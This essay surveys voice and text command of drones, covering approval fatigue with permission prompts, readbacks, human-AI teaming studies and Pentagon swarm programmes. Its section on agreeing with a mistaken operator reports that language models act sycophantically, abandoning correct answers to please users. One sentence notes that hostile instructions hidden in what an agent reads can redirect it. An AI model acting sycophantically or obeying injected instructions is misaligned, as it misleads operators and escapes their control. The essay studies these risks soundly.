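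Henry and colleagues suggest that such a cut-off could greatly reduce errors without slowing the work. But they set it at a level that would also query a quarter of the correct readings. If the software misread 18 orders in 100, the check would catch about 13 of them, miss five and raise about 20 needless questions. The student pilots who listened to the commands also made mistakes, making the wrong movement after 16.1 per cent of the clear ones.

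Better speech recognition reduces errors, but it also makes each question less likely to concern a real one. If the software in the first example misread only one order in 100, the same check would raise about 19 needless questions for every one that concerned a real error. An operator who always answered "yes" would be right about 95% of the time.

### Why people approve without reading

Programmers already face this problem with AI coding assistants, which ask permission before running commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment and reports that only three read the prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

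The AI company Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands when asked to approve them, by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might check more carefully. In real use, though, people approved 97 per cent of individual prompts. They rejected 39 per cent of whole plans, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans more often need changing.

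*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A drone operator who has approved fifty orders in a row hasn't necessarily agreed to let the software skip confirmation.

A more informative approval prompt can help people catch actions that break their instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people approved or denied requests from a software agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43 per cent when they saw the exact action, and 32.5 per cent when they also saw the original instructions and a log of earlier steps. With an added sentence about the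 combined consequence of the steps, the rate was 24 per cent, though this last improvement is uncertain because the groups were small. With the fullest display, people also took about 33 seconds over a typical decision, twice as long as with the short prompt, and rejected slightly more of the safe requests.

The prompt "All five drones will fly home, and drone 4 will leave the casualty" gives the rescue operator a better chance to notice that her order was unwise than "Confirm recall?" does. But it takes longer to read, so the software should save such prompts for orders that could do serious harm.

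### When the order is to stop

Asking the operator to confirm every abort prevents a misheard word from ending a search, but it also delays the aborts she intends. Suppose a rescue helicopter enters the valley and she calls "Abort!" The software asks her to confirm, but she is already talking to the helicopter pilot. If she takes five seconds to answer, a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels another 50 metres. If the software mishears her "yes", it has to ask again.

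The order may then fail to reach the drone. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a drone flying in a university building crowded with Wi-Fi access points. Several commands timed out during flight, including an emergency stop. Waiting for confirmation uses up time the operator might need to send the order again.

A safer rule would make small multirotor drones hover as soon as they receive "stop" or "abort", then ask whether to continue, return or land. If the software had misheard, the search would lose only a few seconds. This would also resolve the confusion between "abort" and "suspend". But hovering is dangerous in the path of a helicopter, and fixed-wing drones can't hover. The operator therefore also needs a button that sends the drones straight to a safe height or place without asking first.

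### Repeating the order back

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions, which is called a readback, so that the controller can correct any mistakes. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The collision shows what can happen without a full readback. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US accident investigation board, describes the radio messages that came before it.

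About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to "pass behind that C-R-J", meaning the airliner. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". Bramble (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the crew heard only "PAT…CRJ" and the controller didn't know it. The instructor pilot answered that they had the aircraft in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. This reply sounded like agreement but didn't repeat the instruction, and the controller approved the request. Several other planes were in view, and the crew could have mistaken one for the CRJ.

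A full readback would probably have revealed the missing words, but Homendy also points to high workload, the design of the helicopter routes and the limits of the collision warnings. The controller was handling 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the crash. He expected the helicopter to stay clear, as helicopters usually did, and that expectation made a problem harder to notice.

A 1998 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, identified three ways readback, the pilot's repetition of an instruction to the controller, can fail. The pilot may repeat the instruction wrongly without the controller noticing, may not repeat it at all, or may correctly repeat a mistaken instruction without the controller noticing the mistake. The third failure matters most for drones, because software can accurately repeat an order that the operator should not have given.

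Software can now compare instructions with readbacks. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts the aircraft's call sign, the command and the numbers from each message and compares them. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a controller gave a heading of 330 and the pilot read back "30". A simpler classifier accepted the readback, but a language model caught the error. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) explains that an incomplete readback should also fail, because the controller can't verify where the aircraft will go if the pilot leaves out the heading. These examples don't show how often such checks succeed.

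When a drone operator gives an order, the software reads it back and she must check it, because only she knows what she meant. The readback must come from the instructions loaded into the drones, not from the transcript. "Drones 2 and 3, south stream, 30 metres" can reveal a wrong drone, a wrong place or a missing condition, while repeating her own words, "Check the stream again", leaves the order ambiguous. Even a good readback won't reveal that "Line Bravo" has moved since the last map update, and a busy operator may hear what she expects to hear.

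### Previewing the plan

A map preview is better than a readback for checking places but less useful for checking conditions. A route that descends through trees looks the same whether or not the drone will wait for a helicopter to leave, unless the preview also shows that condition.

An animated simulation can reveal some faulty plans before a robot acts. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) showed 93 people either a video of a robot's three-dimensional map or a simulation of its plan, and asked them to predict whether the plan would succeed. The simulation clearly helped with plans the robot couldn't carry out, such as opening a fridge while its only hand was full, partly because it included error messages. The improvement wasn't statistically significant for plans that would run to the end but might produce the wrong result. Misunderstood drone orders often produce this second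 kind of plan, since nothing physically prevents a drone from searching the wrong stream.

Approving a written plan can also give false assurance, because the software may carry it out wrongly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as everyday assistants, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks with top-rated plans wrong, about a third, mostly by using wrong details or producing invalid actions. Current models may do better, but this result supports generating the preview from the final flight commands. The preview can still be wrong if its map or wind data is inaccurate.

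### Asking which one

Software that recognises an ambiguous order can ask what the operator meant. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes two earlier methods. KnowNo asks clarifying questions while a language model plans a robot's actions. CLARA first separates clear orders from those that are ambiguous or impossible, then asks about the ambiguous ones.

*OntoPlan* (2026) gives an example of why answers to clarifying questions matter. When a user asked a household robot to bring "the vase Anna gifted me" to the bedroom, the system asked which vase and which bedroom. It succeeded when the user answered but failed when it received a fixed automatic reply. It found the right carton for "the new juice we bought yesterday" either way, so an ambiguous order doesn't always need a question.

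A good clarifying question rules out as many possibilities as it can. If "the clearing" could mean any of eight places, asking about them one by one could take seven questions, while three questions that each halve the list are always enough. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) adds that the question must also be easy for people to answer. "North or south of the stream?" works better than a choice between two grid squares. If the operator has a map, the software could highlight all eight clearings and let her tap one.

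*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) analysed conversations in which one person told another how to build something with blocks. The builders' questions had more to do with uncertainty about the task, such as which way the blocks should face, than with ambiguous wording. They also asked "like that?" about what they had just done. A drone could similarly fly to the first point of its route and send a picture before continuing.

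Clarifying questions can't catch an error that produces a clear but wrong order. If the recogniser turns "report" into "abort", every field is complete and nothing seems to need clarifying. The same is true if the parser drops a condition without recording that it was there.

### Actions that can be undone, and actions that can't

While the software waits for the operator to clarify an order, drones can begin actions that are easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. Two drones could set off towards the streams while the software asks which one she meant, losing only a little time and battery if they start in the wrong direction. Dropping a medical kit or descending into branches may be impossible to undo, so these actions should wait for her answer. This approach limits the harm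 from an error but doesn't detect it, so somebody still has to notice the error and be able to reach the drones.

Fixed limits work even when nobody notices an error. If the autopilot enforces a no-fly zone, the drone will stay out whether the recogniser misheard the order, the parser chose the wrong place or the operator made a bad decision. Anthropic's coding assistant has a similar safeguard called "hard denies". Its automatic check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret files outside the company, so a user who wants one must leave automatic mode. Formal rules for a plan can also block forbidden sequences of actions.

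But most mistakes happen inside the permitted area. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their boundaries but still did more than anyone had asked. Both streams are probably inside the search area, so a boundary won't stop a drone from following the wrong one. A limit can also block a correct order, such as when the hiker is lying inside a no-fly zone around a power line. The team should decide before the search who can lift such a limit and how.

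Commands may also come from someone other than the operator. Hossain and colleagues note that hostile instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads can change the agent's behavior. The software therefore needs to check an order's source as well as its meaning.

An unwise order from an authorized operator is the hardest to catch. Suppose she recalls all five drones when only drone 4 can see the casualty. The order breaks no boundary, and the readback and the map both match what she asked for. To warn her, the software would have to track what each drone is doing for the mission and have a rule for when to object.

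## What changes when the machine talks like a teammate?

If an operator recalled all five drones, a colleague who heard the order might say, "Four's still on the casualty. Leave it there?" Software could raise the same objection only if it had information about the search's purpose and each drone's contribution, and could speak without being asked. Researchers call this kind of collaboration human–AI teaming.

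Under supervisory control, the operator sets the goals and the machine works towards them. In a team, the software also has a record of the shared goal, so it can detect orders that conflict with that goal. The operator and the software depend on each other for information, and each passes on what the other will need without waiting for a request. For example, the operator reports that a helicopter is coming, and the software reports that drone 5 can't stay up much longer.

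The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on military uses of AI, uses mutual dependence to distinguish teammates from tools. A soldier may rely heavily on a map or a helmet, but neither has a role of its own in the mission. By that test, a drone's autopilot is a tool, while software that decides when to interrupt the operator might count as a teammate.

### Three requirements

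A framework by Johnson and Duran, which *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework Based on LLM* (2024) describes, gives designers three requirements for working together:

- **Observability.** The operator can see what the software is doing and what it is working from. Her screen shows that drone 4 is the one watching the casualty.
- **Predictability.** She can anticipate what it will do next. If it swaps drones without asking on one search and asks first on another, she can't plan around it.
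- **Directability.** She can change what it is doing, and the change takes effect in time to matter.

The requirements apply to both the operator and the software, but the software usually has less information. It can read every drone's battery level, but it doesn't have what the ground team has just told the operator over the radio unless she enters it or the software has access to the radio channel.

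They can also conflict. An assistant that sends fewer messages when the operator seems busy may suit her workload, but she can no longer assume that silence means all is well. The robot that based its requests for help partly on its estimate of the person's trust had the same drawback.

### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers think "teammate" is the wrong idea to design around. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, expects future systems to be "supertools and active appliances" instead. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, he calls drones "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control, no matter how much of the flying they do themselves. One of his reasons is that a computer can't be liable for a death, but people who think of it as a partner may expect it to carry some of the blame.

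His other main reason is that designers who copy human teammates may waste what computers do well. In his example, a team's rescue robot sent its operator text messages describing what its camera saw, when a photo would have delivered more detail faster. That is a good argument when the operator has one robot and is looking at the screen. With five drones she can't watch every picture, and a short message can direct her to the right one, though it should bring up the picture rather than replace it.

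The National Academies committee accepts that current AI falls well short of being an effective teammate, but still finds the idea useful. Military teams have long included dogs and other animals, so a teammate needn't be human or have equal authority. The committee also argues that machines need more coordination as they become more capable, and that decades of research on human teams can help designers provide it.

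The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Both want people in charge, and the National Academies committee considers it misleading to give an AI system human-like features. Either side could approve of software that warns the operator about drone 4. They differ more over what a designer should try first. Shneiderman would start with a better display, while the committee would start with what each team member needs from the others. The argument continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays that appeared in print in June 2026.

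According to Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, recent work by the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson suggests that calling AI agents teammates may make people less willing to work with them.

### A software pilot in a crew of three

The best-known test of the idea put a program into a drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulator in which three people normally fly one drone to photograph targets. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies it and a photographer works the camera. Sharing one drone among three people is the reverse of the rescue operator's job, but it shows clearly what each person has to tell the others. The navigator sends the pilot details of the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports when the picture is good.

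The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a "synthetic teammate" to take the pilot's place. It used a computer model of human memory and attention, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it exchanged typed messages with the two human crew members. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and crews with shorter delays tended to score better.

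In the main experiment, ten crews worked with the software pilot, ten with a novice human pilot and ten with an expert. The expert was one of the experimenters, who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
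| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with the software pilot scored slightly higher than those with a novice, but the difference could easily be chance. The software's crews were less efficient at each target, and their mission scores fell between the first mission and the last. Only the expert's crews improved, and they also coped much better with surprises, such as a new target in mid-mission. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that when conditions changed, the software's crews altered their communication and flying less than the expert's crews did.

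The software had more trouble working with people than flying. It averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, well above the novices' 765, but dropped to 608 when its partners were people. The National Academies report attributes the trouble to a failure to anticipate. The software didn't send information before its teammates needed it, so they had to ask, which delayed the work. The people then began to work the same way, and coordination suffered across the whole crew.

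Cooke and colleagues describe this as more "pulling" of information than "pushing". The low number of status updates and the repeated requests support that description. But the crews with the software pilot also asked about one another's status less than the other crews did, 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for the novices' crews. The novices' crews asked less as they gained experience, while the crews with the software pilot asked about as often as before. It may be more accurate to say that the crews with the software pilot told each other less.

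The comparison with novices also favored the software more than it appears to. In four missions the program stopped responding to its teammates, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. They also gave people templates for their messages, because the program struggled with ordinary phrasing. For example, a navigator was supposed to write, "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target," then give the speed limits, height limits and radius in full sentences.

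In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), the journal article on the experiment, McNeese, Demir and colleagues conclude that software could become a full teammate but needs to get better at teamwork. The expert's results suggest starting with a script for when to ask and when to tell, which gave the expert part of their advantage and which software can follow without sophisticated language. The experiment can't show how much the script helped, because the expert also flew better.

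A separate experiment tested whether people behave differently when they believe the pilot is a machine. All 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was a computer. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported early signs that people ignored the supposed computer and wrote to it tersely. In the final results, the two groups had almost identical average scores (256 and 259) and sent similar numbers of messages. Performance seems to matter more than whether people think the pilot is a machine. *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) described a later experiment in which a person secretly played the AI pilot, and found that low-performing teams trusted it less.

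### What a language model would change

A language model could read "H-area next, 50 to 200, no alt limit" without a template, which would remove the software pilot's most visible limitation. It wouldn't necessarily fix the timing of the pilot's messages, because a language model normally produces text only when prompted. Another program would still have to decide when the photographer needs to know the height.

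A direct repeat would put a language model in the pilot's role and compare it with the same novice and expert pilots. The drone studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly address other questions. Ji and colleagues' system proposed plans for one operator to correct, and Saha and colleagues added AI guidance to a triage display. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) comes closer to asking what a teammate should say. It studied how participants acting as drone supervisors interpreted an AI assistant's alerts under time pressure. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness after each of 20 trials but received no feedback on their detection performance, so their ratings reflect how helpful the alerts seemed, which may differ from how much the alerts helped.

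### Better than either alone?

If a team doesn't outperform its best member, that member might as well work alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to check whether human-AI teams do better than the human or the AI alone. Most of the experiments involved choosing between options, such as classifying pictures, and the results are not specific to drones.

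The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended on who was stronger:

| Task in one of the experiments | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
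| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, but people who could barely spot a fake review couldn't, so their changes made the AI's answers worse. Across all the experiments, combining a person with an AI improved performance when the person was stronger (0.46) and reduced it when the AI was stronger (−0.54). If the detector is better than the rescue operator at finding warm shapes in woodland, her corrections may do more harm than good, and she would help more by supplying facts it lacks.

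In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, which is closer to how a drone crew works. The average loss may also partly reflect when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

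Newer studies of generative AI have results much like those of the full set. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Joint results were better in studies that divided the work between person and AI. The researchers caution that these studies may differ in other ways, and that their checks of the AI agents' work were small.

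People may also need to learn when to follow the machine's advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answers. Where people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its uncertainty interval included zero. No study had deliberately varied feedback, so these results are more a reason to run that experiment than proof that feedback works. A rescue team could provide the feedback in training exercises, where it knows where the volunteers are hiding.

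Another way round the problem is to combine judgements, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because the doctors and the AI systems made different mistakes. The operator and the detector could likewise judge the most doubtful pictures independently, and their verdicts could then be combined.

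Drone experiments rarely measure the person, the software and the combination separately. Ji and colleagues came close with simulated rescue missions. Operators and software succeeded more often together than either did alone, and operators alone did better than software alone, although operators working alone had to write code.

### Sounding sure

Listeners usually take a person's hesitation as a sign of doubt, but a language model can fluently describe a picture it has misread. In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a review of decision-support research, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem a "fluency trap", in which trust rises but decisions don't improve. Saha and colleagues describe high trust as critical in drone triage, but their participants' high ratings can't show that the guidance deserved that trust.

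Most experiments on wording use general question answering rather than drone tasks. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Hedging reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

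Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

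A voice may have a similar influence. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people replies from a simulated language model. People rated the information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Replies that used "I" instead of "the system" also seemed more accurate, but only in one of the contexts tested. These ratings don't show that anyone would act differently. They are still a reason to be cautious about giving the rescue operator's alerts a warm, assured voice, since the voice carries no information about the picture.

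Hedging is useful only if the software hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models to give their confidence in their own answers as a percentage and found them generally overconfident. More capable models did better, and today's are more capable still, but a model that judges its confidence well on exam questions may not do so on thermal images of woodland.

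The rescue team can use its own recordings to check how often the assistant's "probably" is right. Suppose the assistant reports "probably a person" 50 times in training, and 20 of those shapes turn out to be people. "Probably" then means 40 per cent, and the team should change the wording or teach the operator what it means. Without that check, she may follow the label even if it is unreliable, just as participants in Conlon and colleagues' study tended to follow random labels.

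### Agreeing with a mistaken operator

A good teammate sometimes has to disagree, but language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on general text tasks. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it. One cause is that developers use people's ratings to adjust a model's answers, and the raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Those five assistants are now old, and the results don't show how often a current model would give way to a drone operator.

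She may mistake the assistant's agreement for confirmation. Suppose each shape is either a person or an animal, and she is right 80 per cent of the time and the assistant 90 per cent. If they judge separately and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 2 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 72 times out of 74, or 97 per cent of the time. But if she asks, "That's a deer, isn't it?" and the assistant always agrees, she is still right only 80 per cent of the time, though she may feel as sure as if a second person had looked.

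The software can avoid some of this by recording its label before she gives hers and then showing that label unchanged. She can also ask "What is this?" instead of suggesting the answer. In practice, their errors are rarely independent, because a branch that hides half the shape makes it harder for both of them to identify. The gain from a second judgement will therefore be smaller than in the example.

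Orders need different treatment, because the operator has the authority to give them and may have information the software lacks. When she recalls all five drones, the software could bring four home immediately, keep drone 4 over the casualty and ask, "Drone 4 is the only one watching the casualty. Recall it too?" If she answers yes, it should recall drone 4 without further questions. The emergency button should bypass this confirmation.

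## How far have armed forces taken spoken command of drones?

Armed forces want one person to be able to direct a group of drones with a spoken order, but in the war in Ukraine a single drone usually needs several people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Ukrainian and Russian forces typically use three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Each drone has its own pilot, another person monitors the sensors and watches for signs of jamming, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

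Ukraine's Delta software helps such teams work together. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and now combines reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, carries live video and helps keep drones out of one another's way. Delta is widely used in the war, but people still fly the drones, and nothing in Bondar and Mande's account suggests that either army commands groups of them by voice in combat. They write that nobody has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself, though later in the paper they say Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

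American units have a different problem because, according to CSIS, every drone manufacturer supplies control software that works only with its own drones. A commander with aircraft from one company and boats from another therefore can't direct them all from one screen or with one spoken order.

### The Orchestrator challenge

Through its Orchestrator challenge, the Pentagon is asking companies for a single layer of software that works with vehicles from any maker. DIU runs the challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from the Replicator programme. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Replicator was supposed to buy thousands of drones quickly but missed a delivery goal. The article also describes two earlier Navy efforts, one in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another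 in which drones followed movements planned in advance.

The software has to accept voice, text and touch ("haptic") input. Requiring all three makes sense, because operators at the Air Force's IMPACT station nearly always chose the mouse over speech. Their speech system was much cruder than today's, but some commanders may still prefer menus.

The sample orders vary widely in difficulty. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names the vehicles and the formation, so an operator can check the result at a glance. In *Team Players*, a 2026 article for a maritime magazine, Strachan quotes a harder one: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The software has to work out which vessel is meant. If the only position 20 kilometres away is within radar range, it also has to choose which instruction to follow, because the order doesn't rank them. Strachan warns that language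 models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions.

Companies could enter only before the first round of tests, which DIU calls a sprint, and had to complete each sprint to reach the next. Breaking Defense reported that they had to be ready within ten days of selection and that the phases would follow over about six months. DroneDJ (2026) listed five phases. The early ones involve only software, so a company can do well in them without showing that an operator can follow what real vehicles are doing. The later ones use real vehicles and move on to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which The Decoder understood to include attacking targets.

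Most of what is known about the competitors comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites them as saying that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Two of the sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

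That limits OpenAI's role, but translation can still determine where the drones go. If the translator turns "the north bank" into the south bank, or drops an "unless", another company's software may carry out the wrong order as given. Dividing the work between companies also means someone has to test the whole chain, because an order could go wrong between parts that each pass their own tests.

Google was among the successful applicants to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but told the government on 11 February it was withdrawing (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Bloomberg reviewed records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. People familiar with the matter said Anthropic submitted a proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone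 Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, 2026). Sources also named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors (Bloomberg, *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech*, 2026).

The challenge has taken longer than its original six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November 2026 but said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete. In the same announcement, Max Strasiser, a SEAL who works on the Navy's uncrewed systems, said the new capabilities "cut operator workload". The announcement contained no measurements to support this.

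### Demonstrations and company claims

Primordial Labs, a company in New Haven, has software called Anura that lets people give drones tasks by speaking. Breaking Defense reports that the company says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators, and that it has demonstrated them to reporters, including Breaking Defense's own. The demonstrations are better evidence than a press release because outsiders saw drones respond to speech, but they can't show how often the software misunderstands tired soldiers who choose their own words.

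In October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems announced that it would build Anura into combat vehicles such as the Abrams tank (Szondy, 2026, *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank*). Anura works offline, so it could still interpret orders without a connection to a distant data centre. The crew would still need a working link to any drone outside the tank, and they would have to fit their orders in between radio calls and conversations with one another. In the simulated Black Hawk experiment, commanders with a similar mix of work did worse with voice alone than with touch.

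The Russian research and production centre Ushkuynik presented comparable software at a drone congress in St Petersburg on 7 October, according to Mironov (2026), *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса*, a report for the state broadcaster's news site. An operator speaks or types an order for a group of ground or air drones. The software checks whether they can carry it out, divides the mission among them and waits for the operator to confirm before starting.

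This is approval before action, level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, at least for the start of the mission. The feasibility check might catch an order to search more ground than the batteries allow. It wouldn't catch a misheard place name if the drones could reach the wrong place too, so the operator's confirmation is useful only if she can see where they are going. Mironov doesn't describe what the operator sees when she confirms or give any error rates. The developers say a person can fully control and follow the mission, but a congress presentation is weak evidence of that and no evidence of use in combat.

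The Pentagon's "Swarm Forge" video shows an experiment on 8 January 2026 in which one drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator said the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader then found them with its camera. But the video is less than 90 seconds long and doesn't establish how much the operator knew or whether she could have stopped the attack.

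Company descriptions can be vaguer still. Scout AI says its Fury Orchestrator software assigns tasks in natural language, changes the plan as the mission goes on and assesses the damage afterwards, with a person "in the loop for supervision". That phrase could mean that the person approves each attack, or only that she can watch and intervene.

### When a drone is acting on an old order

Drones in combat will often be out of contact, because hills block radio signals and enemies jam them. The Orchestrator software may therefore eventually have to run without access to remote computers, according to the guidance quoted by Breaking Defense. To prevent "false assumptions of control", its displays must realistically show the state of communications and what the drones are doing by themselves.

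Suppose the operator at the bridge sends drone 2 north along a road at 14:00. At 14:06 the drone passes behind a ridge and loses contact. A minute later, a friendly patrol radios that it is on the same road, so she says, "All drones, hold." The other three stop, but drone 2 doesn't receive the order and keeps flying north at 10 metres a second. By 14:10 it is 2.4 kilometres from its last position on her map.

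If the map still shows drone 2 by the ridge with the label "Holding", both the position and the label are wrong, and she may tell the patrol that all the drones have stopped. A spoken reply could make the mistake more convincing. If the orchestrator answers "Holding" when only the software at her station has processed her order, she may take that as a report from the drones.

A better display would separate the steps between giving an order and seeing it carried out:

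| Status of the "hold" order | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Sent at 14:07 | The order left her station |
| Received | The drone has the order but may not have acted on it |
| Drone reports holding at 14:08 | The drone had stopped by 14:08 |
| Not received; last contact 14:06 | The drone may still be following the road |

The display should also show the order drone 2 was last known to be following, how far the drone could have flown since then, and what it will do if the link stays down. If the drone is set to turn back after five minutes without contact, she can warn the patrol to expect it on the road until at least 14:11 and again on its way home.

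Problems can also arise when the link returns. Suppose drone 2 comes back into range at 14:20, after the patrol has left and the operator has given the drone a new task. If the software delivers the old "hold" order after the new one, the drone may stop. Each order therefore needs a timestamp, and in many cases an expiry time, so the drone can discard it when it no longer applies.

These measures work best when the drone behaves predictably. But the Pentagon also wants software that can change its plan when new information arrives, even when it can't reach a person. If drone 2 may leave the road to investigate a truck, the operator can infer much less about its position from its last order. The designer can limit how far the drone may depart from the order while out of contact, or show the operator a wider area where it might be. Either way, a single dot on the map would be misleading because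 it would imply that the drone's position is known precisely.

### Two dozen boats, one connection

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network cut contact with two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats, leaving them adrift off California and halting a test for almost an hour, according to a Reuters article republished by Marine Link as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Reuters cited internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

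The fan-out formula assumes that drones are independent, which isn't true when they share a connection. If each of 24 boats had a separate link that failed for one hour in a hundred, it would be practically impossible for all 24 links to fail at once. With one shared link, all 24 boats lose contact whenever it fails. The operator then can't help any of them through that link, however many she is supervising.

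Adding vehicles can also overload the communications link. During tests in April 2025, Starlink had difficulty carrying the data needed to control several systems, and a Navy safety report quoted by Marine Link described "limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also attributed the trouble partly to radios and a network from two other suppliers. If a link can carry 20 position reports a second, five drones can each report four times a second, but 40 drones can each report only once every two seconds. The operator of the larger fleet therefore has more drones to follow and older information about each. Live video uses far more data than position reports, so it is likely to degrade first.

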